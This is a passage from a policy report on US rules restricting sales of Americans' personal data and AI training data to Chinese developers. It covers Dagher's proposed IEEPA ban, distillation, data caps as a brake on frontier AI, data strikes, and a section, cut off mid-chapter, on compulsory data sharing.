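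The rule bans data brokerage, which it defines more broadly than most privacy laws do. The definition includes any sale or licence of data to a party that did not collect it from the people concerned, so it covers a company that sells its own users' records. The fitness app described earlier could not sell its 100,000 runners' routes to Alibaba, though the federal bill on health and location data would let it sell them directly to an American AI developer. The rule also bans any deal that gives a restricted party access to bulk human genetic data.

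Vendor, employment and investment agreements are legal if the American company takes security measures, according to PolicyRisk, a website about regulation. For example, an American insurer could hire programmers in Shenzhen if its systems kept them from reading customers' records. It would also need a compliance programme and a yearly audit.

The limits apply only to "bulk" data, and the amount that counts as bulk depends on how sensitive the data is. Everything a seller has transferred to the same party over the previous 12 months counts toward that amount, so splitting a sale into small batches does not avoid the limits.

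| Type of data about Americans | The rule applies above |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological data, such as proteins in the blood | 1,000 people |
| Faces, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |
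| Data about government staff or sensitive government sites | No minimum |

Unlike California's privacy law, the rule covers de-identified data. A hospital group could not sell 20,000 patients' records to a Chinese developer, even with the names removed.

A civil violation can cost $366,136 or twice the value of the transaction, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Implements Bulk Personal Data Transfer Restrictions*. A company that sold a dataset for $5 million could owe $10 million. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

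The bans took effect on 8 April 2025, and the duties to audit and report followed in October, according to the Justice Department's *Data Security* page. For the first three months, the department held back from most civil enforcement against companies trying to comply. There is little public information about enforcement since then.

### The 2024 act on data brokers

Congress passed a separate law in April 2024, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act. It bars data brokers from providing sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company that one of these countries controls. A company counts as controlled if owners based in such a country hold at least 20 per cent of it, compared with 50 per cent under the Justice Department's rule. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

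The act has no minimum volume, so selling one person's medical file can violate it. Its list of sensitive data also includes private emails and text messages, which the Justice Department's rule does not list. If an intermediary sold a Chinese developer the Slack archive of a failed start-up with 50 employees, with their names still in it, the sale would probably violate the act, even though the archive would probably fall below the rule's minimums.

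The act covers only data brokers, so it would not stop the fitness app from selling its own users' routes, although the Justice Department's rule would.

Some sales may have continued anyway. The 33 brokers that told California they had supplied buyers in the four countries filed their reports well after the act took effect. But several later said their answers were mistakes, and not every transfer would have involved data that the act covers.

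### What American vendors sell to Chinese laboratories

Both laws protect Americans from espionage and blackmail. A set of practice tasks without personal records poses neither risk, and Dagher notes that section 202.249 of the Justice Department's rule excludes it.

The most-quoted figure for these sales comes from Forbes, which reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers all kinds of labelling work, and Forbes gave no separate figure for reinforcement-learning environments.

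If the estimate is right, the six laboratories spend an average of about $83 million a year each. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Rachel Hovde, 2025) puts the figure at roughly $1 billion for each leading laboratory. On these figures, Chinese developers would be useful but fairly small customers for the vendors.

The evidence that some sales take place is stronger than the evidence about their size. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, named nine vendors in an investigation on 11 November, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible. EconoTimes reports that the strength of the evidence varied between companies, and that ChinaTalk did not show that all nine had sold environments. The most specific finding was that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

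Chinese laboratories also ask for data on particular subjects. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, they came to a machine-learning conference in Seoul with lists of data they wanted to buy. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. However, ChinaTalk did not establish that vendors had sold Chinese laboratories any data on cybersecurity or biology.

### How much the purchases help

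SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold training environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments greatly improved Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. SemiAnalysis follows the industry closely, but this is its judgement, and nobody outside the laboratories has compared versions of the models trained with and without the environments.

Mercor has published a test that gives some idea of how much such tasks can improve a model. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. On 480 separate tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent, the equivalent of 54 more tasks. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost about $400,000 to $3.9 million.

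Mercor was advertising its own product, and the result does not show whether skills outside its benchmark improved. Still, the gain is large for fewer than 2,000 tasks, which suggests that a restriction could stop 90 per cent of the trade and still let through enough data to make a significant difference.

### The congressional report and the dispute over Mercor

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC [Chinese] models". The committees recommended that Congress examine these data sales, according to Fenkell.

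The inquiry was mainly about why American companies use Chinese models. The foreword names three companies that received document requests: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. None is a data vendor. The committees also consulted AI developers and received classified briefings, so they may know more about the vendors' sales than they published.

In December, the founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers. The Russian journalist Куликова relays Forbes's account of the quarrel in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

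Mercor's monthly revenue in June 2026 was equivalent to $2 billion a year, 茄子 reports. One per cent of that, using Foody's figure, is $20 million, or 4 per cent of the $500 million that Forbes estimates Chinese laboratories spend with American vendors. Either other vendors receive at least 96 per cent of the money or one of the numbers is wrong. Mercor's share could grow, because it plans to open an office in Asia next year to win customers that include Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

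Scale AI would gain from limits on its competitors' Chinese sales, but Fenkell also makes a more substantial argument, that practice tasks reflect the priorities of the lab that ordered them. A Chinese lab that obtained similar tasks might therefore learn which skills its American competitors were trying to improve. The risk is greatest when a vendor adapts one customer's environment for another, though Fenkell gives no example of this happening.

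Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, says that a vendor should not win federal contracts while it helps a company that the Pentagon has designated as a Chinese military company (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Such a rule would be simpler than a ban, but it would not restrain vendors that do not want government contracts.

### Dagher's proposal

Dagher proposes that the president sign a new order under IEEPA declaring the supply of AI development services to countries such as China a national emergency. The Justice Department would then add a section on these services to the Data Security Program. The department would list the types of data covered, from experts' written reasoning to reinforcement-learning environments, and update the list as the technology changed.

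The department would also publish a list of Chinese AI developers, and vendors could not sell them any covered data. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have a know-your-customer duty to find out who really owned the buyer and what model the data would train. A vendor that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable.

Suppose an unfamiliar company in Singapore orders 5,000 programming tasks from an American vendor. The vendor checks its shareholders and finds that a listed Chinese developer owns it, so the sale is illegal. If the company instead has independent owners but cannot say what model it is building, the vendor should treat that as a warning sign and refuse. The hardest case is a company that has independent owners and a plausible project but secretly passes the tasks on to a Chinese developer.

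Dagher argues that such checks are realistic because a vendor has only a few large customers, whereas an AI company has millions. He would also rely on informers. Under existing law, the government pays people who report IEEPA violations 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, from a $300 million fund. Each leading vendor employs tens of thousands of contractors, and any of them might notice a suspicious order. But contractors do not always know who the final customer is, so the best informers would probably be the vendors' own sales staff and engineers.

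A year earlier, Hovde, policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had proposed a different agency. She wanted the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, to monitor data-labelling companies. She worried, among other things, that a foreign investor could get access to an American vendor's data without buying any of it. Dagher's proposal focuses on customers, so it would also have to cover investors to address that concern.

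The bureau already has some power over one of the alleged buyers. The House committees note that Zhipu, the company behind the Z.ai brand, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software and technology. Selling Zhipu an environment may already require a licence because an environment is partly software, though a written set of legal questions is less likely to require one.

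### The exception for informational materials

A president cannot use IEEPA to stop the export of information or "informational materials", such as books, films, photographs and news reports. Congress added this exception, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format. In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok, partly because the videos on the app were informational materials.

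Dagher's answer is to regulate a service instead of the information itself. His rule would apply to data that a vendor designs to a customer's specifications, but not to open datasets and environments that anyone can download. The Treasury Department has long drawn a similar line in its sanctions rules, where it applies the exception for informational materials to works that already exist but not to the service of creating something new for a sanctioned customer. The Data Security Program also supports his approach, because it limits informational materials to expressive works and excludes technical or functional data.

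The argument is strongest for a simulated workplace built to order, which is software made to train a machine. It is weaker for a collection of legal opinions written by experienced lawyers, since people could read them as they would a textbook. It is weaker still for anything a vendor has already made. EconoTimes reports that Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. A vendor could write 1,000 tasks, put them in a catalogue and argue that it was exporting an existing work.

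| What a Chinese developer buys | Data Security Program | 2024 act | Dagher's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations of 100,000 Americans, from a broker | Banned | Banned | Already banned |
| A small start-up's emails with names, from an intermediary | Probably legal | Probably banned | No change |
| Programming tasks made to its order | Legal | Legal | Banned if the developer is listed |
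| The same vendor's ready-made tasks | Legal | Legal | Unclear |
| A free public set of tasks | Legal | Legal | Legal |

Ready-made tasks are the most difficult case in the table. If the courts protected their sale, vendors would have reason to sell Chinese customers standard products instead of custom ones. Chinese developers could then no longer order tasks aimed at their own models' weaknesses, but they could still buy a great many ready-made ones. Congress could remove the doubt about IEEPA's reach by passing a law that did not depend on it, though vendors could still challenge that law under the First Amendment.

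### Copying and resale

A buyer can copy a dataset in minutes, and thieves can steal it without any sale. Hackers broke into Mercor in the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treated the breach as a sign that America's lead in specialised data could disappear quickly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the attack and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by late July.

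Copying undermines this restriction less than it would undermine a restriction on ordinary text. A developer trains on a set of tasks until its model solves most of them, then needs harder ones. It also wants tasks that address its own model's mistakes. A stolen archive provides neither, so a developer that relied on theft would have to keep stealing new tasks. But a single leak could still produce a gain like the one in Mercor's test.

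Dagher argues that a ban is worthwhile if it raises Beijing's costs, even if some data still gets through. He points out that smugglers get advanced chips into China too, and that nobody takes this as a reason to export them freely. However, smuggling would undermine a data ban more than it does chip controls, because each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, while one smuggled file can be copied to every laboratory in China.

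The existing programme tries to prevent resale through third countries. An American company that sells covered personal data to any foreign business must contractually forbid the buyer to pass it on to a country of concern, according to Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025). The seller must also report any known or suspected breach. Dagher's rule could use the same clause. The clause would deter an established company that wanted to keep buying from American vendors much more than it would deter a shell company set up for one purchase.

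Vendors can mark their products to make resale easier to trace. A vendor might give each customer's copy slightly different invented names and numbers, then question a Chinese model about them. This would work only if the model had memorised the details, which is less likely when it learns by practising tasks than when it learns to predict text.

### Suppliers outside the United States

Chinese developers could also buy from vendors that American law does not reach. The headline of Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* indicates that Appen, an Australian company, works for Chinese model builders. An American ban would send Appen new customers unless Australia adopted a similar rule. The House committees recommend working with allies on lasting rules, which would be essential for a restriction of this kind.

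China's own data industry is a more important alternative, but Dagher considers it underdeveloped. He quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable with the American one. A co-founder of Z.ai has complained that China's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered". Practitioners told Epoch AI that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing thousands of them without letting quality slip is difficult. American vendors have had years of practice at this.

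Chinese companies are now building the same kind of business. Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals to show a model how they do their work. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports pay of 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $70) for a task that can take hours. On 3 June 2026 China's National Data Administration called on industry experts to do more of this work, including scoring models' practice attempts.

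Chinese labs also make much of their training material themselves. The blogger tomwong001 writes in *The data industry is still immature* that these labs find the data on sale poor and usually prefer to build environments in-house. ByteDance and Alibaba have their own annotation teams. A ban would hurt such labs less than it would hurt labs that depended on Surge AI or Mercor.

A ban could also help Chinese vendors by removing their strongest competitors. In early 2026, Chinese investors were already backing local vendors that hoped to undercut American ones. If Alibaba and Tencent could no longer buy from American vendors, the local vendors would have guaranteed customers and could learn from filling their orders. A ban would probably affect Chinese models more in the short term than in the long term.

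Cheap labour is not enough to make good tasks, which also require computing power. Vendors use leading models to draft tasks and grade attempts, and Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on its staff. China is short of advanced chips, and any chip used to generate practice tasks is unavailable for training. That supports Dagher's narrower claim that a ban would make Chinese developers use scarce resources to produce something they can now buy.

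### Copying American models instead

Distillation is the cheapest substitute for bought data. Suppose a developer sends a million programming problems to a leading model and gets answers of 2,000 tokens each. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $30,000. The developer can run each program, discard those that fail and train on the rest. Buying a million solutions from experts at even $200 each would cost $200 million.

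In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, may have trained their models on large numbers of answers from American models. According to Easy Mandarin News' *U.S. Says Six Chinese AI Companies Learned Extensively from U.S. Models* (2026), the agencies believe the companies used fake accounts and relay services to get around restrictions, and made millions of requests. The agencies did not publish full records, so outsiders cannot easily check the accusation.

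China's Foreign Ministry denied the accusation and said that Chinese AI relies on China's own scientific and technological ability. Two months earlier, the Commerce Ministry had made the opposite accusation, saying that many American companies "have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Both governments could be right, since distillation is common and not necessarily illegal. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, so they can hardly stop anyone from training on the models' answers.

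Distillation mostly teaches a model what a stronger model can already do. Training on automatically scored tasks can go further, because it can reward solutions that no existing model would have produced. A Chinese lab that wanted to overtake the American leaders would therefore still need good tasks, but one content to stay a few months behind might not.

Dagher cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that Chinese laboratories turn to American models' answers because China's own data industry is immature. If Washington stopped only vendors' sales of tasks, or American developers blocked only distillation, those laboratories would have more reason to use the other source. Vendors are easier to police, so a ban on sales without better protection for models would close the smaller gap.

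Protection for models has tightened. In late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The more these efforts succeed, the more a ban on data sales would matter.

### Trade rules and China's own controls

Trade law is unlikely to stop the United States from restricting data sales to Chinese AI companies. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member to treat one trading partner worse than another, but they make an exception for essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review a country's use of this exception, a view the United States rejects. Even if China won a case, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate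 Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. China filed a WTO complaint about American controls on chip exports in 2022, and the United States tightened them the next year.

Retaliation is a more realistic risk. China's Data Security Law of 2021 allows the government to respond to discriminatory restrictions on data and related technology with its own measures. It could, for example, stop Chinese professionals from working for American vendors or limit what foreign companies may take out of the country.

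China already has strict controls on data exports. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad personal data on more than a million people, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. It also needs an assessment to export any quantity of "important data", a loosely defined class of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. These rules apply to all destinations, while the American programme applies to six countries.

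The Commerce Ministry may extend such controls to AI. Dagher writes that it has reportedly begun consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of their most important training data out of China. He takes this as evidence that Beijing sees such data as a strategic asset. The consultations may also be a response to American pressure, and they may not lead to rules.

At the same time, Beijing wants foreigners to use some Chinese data. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a plan to build high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields and share them internationally. According to the newsletter Forward Future, one state-backed collection, WanJuan, includes material chosen to fit "mainstream Chinese values". Free datasets of this kind could influence how foreign models describe China, so a government can have reason to share them even while it restricts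 data that gives its companies an advantage.

American developers would probably lose little if China kept its best training data at home, because they buy mainly from American vendors. They might find it harder, though, to get Chinese professional writing, which is scarce on the open web.

### Whether a ban would concentrate capability in American companies

A successful ban would widen the gap between American and Chinese models, as intended. This would make AI capability more concentrated among countries. It could also make it more concentrated among companies, because Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run, and these compete with the paid services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

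The House committees found that open Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States has no open model that can compete at the price and performance customers want. An American start-up that builds its product on a downloaded Chinese model avoids paying a leading American developer for every answer. If the Chinese models fell further behind, more start-ups would depend on the three leading American developers. The committees want the United States to build an alternative, which would reduce that dependence if it succeeded.

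A ban might also raise prices for the vendors' remaining customers. Suppose a vendor needs $1 million to cover the cost of an environment and expects to sell it to four American laboratories and one Chinese one. Each would have to pay $200,000. Without the Chinese laboratory, the other four would each have to pay $250,000. The increase would hardly affect Google but might matter to a small developer. The effect across the industry should be modest because Chinese laboratories account for a small part of the vendors' sales.

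Know-your-customer checks would be harder on small companies than on large ones. A vendor knows who owns Anthropic and what Anthropic is training. The vendor would have to ask more questions of a new European developer with a Chinese minority shareholder, and might decide a small order was not worth the risk. The Justice Department could limit this harm by telling vendors in advance which checks were sufficient.

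The case for a ban despite these drawbacks is strongest for data that teaches dangerous skills. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer rated it as capable as Mythos Preview, an American model that, according to the House committees, was judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars. A ban limited to cybersecurity and biology tasks would leave most of the trade alone and do less than a broader ban to weaken the Chinese models that American start-ups use. But it would still allow the sale of general programming tasks, which may also improve a model's hacking, although ChinaTalk cautions that coding practice does not necessarily do so.

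## Whether limiting data can slow frontier AI

American restrictions on data sales are meant to slow one country's developers. Some researchers want to use control of data to slow the most capable AI everywhere, so that governments have time to prepare for it. Data limits alone probably could not do this, because developers can replace much of the data a law restricts, and officials would have much more trouble monitoring datasets than computer chips. Data limits look more promising for keeping particular dangerous skills out of models.

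### The case for data as a brake

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that more computing power is of limited use without more data, since training on the same text again helps less each time. Good data is scarce. People write it, platforms and crawlers gather it, vendors sell it, and developers clean it and train on it. A government could set rules at any of these stages.

Data rules might also do things that limits on chips cannot. Nobody can yet reliably monitor what the owner of a running data centre does with its chips. Limits on chips also apply equally to a model learning to forecast the weather and one learning to design a pathogen, while a rule about data can single out the dangerous material.

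The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough idea of how strict a limit on data would have to be. If a limit halved the text available for a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the developer could reach the same error by training a larger model. Under the corrected version of the scaling law, that model would be 2.6 times as large and need about 30 per cent more computing power, since the computing power for training is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. Under the original version, it would be 9.3 times as large and need 4.7 times the computing power. Under the corrected version, no increase in model size could make up for losing more than about 85 per cent of the text.

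Better training methods would then shorten the delay. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, developers would make up the extra 30 per cent in about three months, and the factor of 4.7 in about 17 months. Repeated text and synthetic data would shorten the delay further. However, a larger model costs more to run for every answer.

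### How the controls would work

Hausenloy and colleagues' know-your-customer rule would cover buyers in every country, whereas Dagher's checks are meant to expose hidden Chinese buyers. For large orders or certain types of data, a vendor would have to confirm the buyer's identity with an independent source, keep a record of the sale and tell the government. Banks already make similar checks to prevent money laundering. The rule could expose a secret project buying data on a large scale, but Google and OpenAI could keep buying as before.

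Under a reporting requirement, developers that spend more than a set amount on training, along with their vendors, would tell a government auditor the size, sources and composition of their pretraining and post-training datasets and how the developer had filtered them. Any cap on data would depend on such reports, because officials cannot limit an amount they do not know. But the reports would be hard to check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists two relevant unsolved problems: verifying what a model was trained on, and letting outsiders examine a dataset without exposing the private information in it.

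Dataset security means encrypting training data, limiting who can open it and auditing access, much as developers already do for their models' parameters. Hausenloy and colleagues would extend this protection to the software that generates synthetic data. They warn that anyone who stole a leading developer's pretraining data might be able to build a similarly capable model. Better security would therefore slow companies that copy the leaders without slowing the leaders.

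Canary tokens are random strings that a data producer hides in a document to reveal unauthorised use. The producer registers the string with a regulator, which privately passes it on to developers. The developers must search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model is shown the first ten digits of a random 20-digit string and correctly supplies the rest, it almost certainly trained on the document or a copy, because the chance of guessing ten random digits correctly is one in ten billion.

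If a test doesn't find the string, the model may still have been trained on the documents without memorising it. The same is true of the marked copies that vendors could sell. A dishonest developer could also use the regulator's list to delete the strings and keep the documents.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, suggests adding dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Roughly, it checks whether the model predicts that dataset better than similar text it has never seen. Singhal accepts that neither method proves a developer obeyed the rules, but both give auditors evidence that does not depend on the developer's word.

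Hausenloy and colleagues propose introducing the markers first, then reporting and customer checks. If these were not enough, they would add security rules and require developers to filter out dangerous material. None of these measures limits how much data a developer may use. To slow frontier AI, a government would have to add a cap or a licence, which would give developers a strong reason to look for substitutes.

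### Whether data is the main constraint

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not last, partly because supply-chain rules do not cover synthetic data that a developer makes for itself. In 2024 they did not consider synthetic data a workable replacement for human data, but they thought it might eventually become the main source of data.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considers data "unlikely to be the main obstacle" to further progress. He was writing when several leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of text. But models were still improving, partly because developers let them reason for longer before answering. Developers also seemed to be using existing models to generate new training data, so a company with enough chips could turn computing power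 into data. OpenAI's rapid gains in pretraining since February 2026 suggest that the slowdown he described was temporary, which makes data even less likely to be the main constraint.

Caputo still sees two uses for data rules. The government could require any developer that trained on more than a set amount of data, or on especially sensitive data, to notify it and submit the model for testing. A government or private body could also hold the most sensitive datasets and give only vetted researchers access, as already happens in some nuclear and biological research.

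The second idea has some support from research on small models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that was far worse than GPT-3.5 at answering questions until specialised training made it better. It also compares two models that pick out objects in photographs. One with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in design.

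If the right data can matter more than a model's size, restricting access to a few dangerous datasets could be worthwhile even if nobody can limit data in general. In that case, a cap on volume could also miss the most important data, since a small specialised dataset would fall well below the cap.

### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) rates chips and data on four properties that make an input easier to regulate.

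| Property | Chips | Data | Main reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | A large data centre can cover several football fields, while a dataset fits on hard drives |
| Excludability | High | Medium | An owner can cut off a user's access to chips, but nobody can recall a published file |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Officials can count chips and look up their speed, while a trillion tokens may be valuable or worthless |
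| Concentration of supply | High | Low | One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while billions of people produce data |

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of the chip supply chain by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000. The machines for printing advanced chips score 10,000, advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, scores 4,174. According to an industry count, four American vendors hold more than 75 per cent of the market for made-to-order data, which implies a score of at least 1,400 for that market.

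Data vendors are a more promising target for regulation than the web as a whole, but they are much easier to replace than chip suppliers. Chip-printing machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, whereas a new data vendor mainly needs experts, software and good managers.

Chip controls have weaknesses too. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a plan in which countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips in monitored data centres and inspect one another. The plan focuses on training because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Smuggling or secret stockpiles could defeat it, and better methods would steadily lower the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. The plan therefore also restricts some AI research, but it does not ration data.

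Singhal would combine chip monitoring with tests such as dataset inference. Monitoring can show that a large training run took place but not what data the model was trained on, and the tests could provide some of that information.

### Lawful ways round a sales ban

If a government banned all sales of data to AI developers, a developer could collect more data from its own users by launching a free app, offering discounts to customers who let it record their work, or changing the terms of an existing product. To prevent this, the law would have to regulate training as well as sales, for example by requiring each user's consent. Developers would then lose many of the user corrections that help them find where their models fail, and people would face even more requests for permission. A company with a billion users might still get consent from enough of them to train its models, while a start-up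 with a few thousand might not.

A developer can also buy the company that holds the data. In March 2025 xAI acquired X in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's debt. Musk promised to "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" (Bensinger, *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*). xAI had already been training on X's posts, so the merger secured its existing access to them. SpaceX acquired xAI, and the archive with it, in February 2026, according to PrivSource's *xAI Acquires X (formerly Twitter)* (2025), an entry in a database of company deals.

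A law could treat such a merger as a transfer of data and require a regulator's permission, or forbid the buyer from training on the records it acquired. Either rule would make many start-ups harder to sell, and investors might put less money into them. The law might not have made much difference to the merger of X and xAI, since Musk ran both companies and they were already sharing data.

A large investment can raise similar concerns without a full takeover. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who kept his seat on Scale's board. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the shares carried no voting rights. According to the newsletter Data Phoenix, the deal therefore did not qualify for antitrust review, though regulators could still open one if they suspected the companies had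 designed it to avoid scrutiny or harm competition.

Scale's other customers worried that Meta would find out what they were developing. Çelebi (2025) reported in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta’s $14.3B stake* that Google had planned to pay Scale $200 million that year but had begun talks with Scale's competitors. OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale, according to Fortune (2025). Three days later, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was ending the relationship. Scale insisted that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data.

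*How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a flurry of deals as Meta's competitors moved to other vendors. Meta's investment in Scale therefore did little to cut competitors off from made-to-order data. A social network's archive would be much harder to replace. Regulators could review any large stake in a major data holder, even one without voting rights, but vendors would then find it slower and more expensive to raise money.

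The third way around a ban is federated learning, which trains a model without moving the data. Suppose ten hospitals may not sell their patients' records. A developer sends each hospital a copy of its model, each hospital trains its copy on its own records, and the developer averages the ten sets of changed parameters. No record leaves a hospital, but the final model has been trained on the records of all ten. A law could prevent this by restricting access to data as well as sales, as the Data Security Program does for China. Without exceptions, however, such a law would also stop medical researchers from using a method that protects patients' privacy.

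A developer could also train its model in a country that still allowed data sales. Only an international agreement could prevent this, and it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot confirm that a government has no hidden copy of a dataset.

### When people withhold their data

The people who produce data could also limit the supply. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes data strikes, in which people delete their data or stop providing it so that a company has less to train on. They might leave a service or keep using it with privacy tools. The effect depends on how quickly the company's models get worse as it loses data.

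No published experiment seems to have measured how many people would have to take part to hold back a frontier model. The corrected Chinchilla law allows a rough estimate. If everyone contributes equally and a share s of them withdraw, the part of the model's error that comes from limited data is multiplied by

(1 − s)^−0.37

A strike by 10 per cent of contributors would raise this part of the error by 4 per cent, and a strike by half would raise it by 29 per cent. Doubling it would take a strike by about 85 per cent of contributors. For the trillion-parameter model described above, the 10 per cent strike would raise the total error by less than 0.1 per cent.

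These figures could understate the effect because a strike reduces the variety of data as well as the amount. Jin and colleagues found that variety matters even when the amount of data stays the same. Some people also contribute more than others, so a strike by a tenth of a site's members could remove half its posts. *Data Leverage* suggests recruiting these heavy users or concentrating on one subject, such as a single genre in a film recommender. The physicians and programmers who write practice tasks might have even more power because there are fewer of them and they are harder to replace.

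A data strike mainly cuts off new data, because existing models keep what they have already learned. Strikes are also hard to organise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points to a free-rider problem, in which people who keep using the service benefit from a successful strike without giving anything up.

A group can also change its data instead of withholding it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that people who coordinated changes to their playlists could influence a music recommender. Changing data may require far fewer people than withholding it, because a missing record is hardly noticeable among millions, while a model can learn an unusual pattern that many users repeat. But this tactic pushes a model in a chosen direction and would not slow AI in general.

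*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users negotiate with AI companies as groups. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards zero. If many producers pool their work under a trusted intermediary, the intermediary can refuse a poor offer on behalf of all of them. It could negotiate payment, how a company may use the data, and what the company must disclose. Members would also have to block crawlers, or the company could take the material without a deal.

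Joint bargaining of this kind may break antitrust law, because sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask American regulators to state that such groups are legal. Unions have already had some success. Spirit Airlines' flight attendants won stricter privacy terms before the company sold its records to Google. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) gives the Hollywood strikes as an example of effective organising by people whose work and likenesses can serve as training data. But the Hollywood unions withheld labour that studios needed every day, which gave them more power than withholding old scripts would have.

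Vincent and colleagues think collective bargaining would improve AI models rather than slow AI, because people who share in the profits have a reason to keep producing good data. A group that wanted to slow frontier AI would have to refuse to sell at any price, and its members would give up the income that makes bargaining attractive.

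## Forcing companies to share data or keep datasets apart

A ban on selling personal data would leave Google's search logs with Google. A government that mainly wants to prevent concentration among companies could instead make large holders share data with their competitors. It could also stop a company from combining the personal data it collects through its different services. American and European authorities have both ordered Google to share search data, and Google is appealing both orders.

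### The case for compulsory sharing

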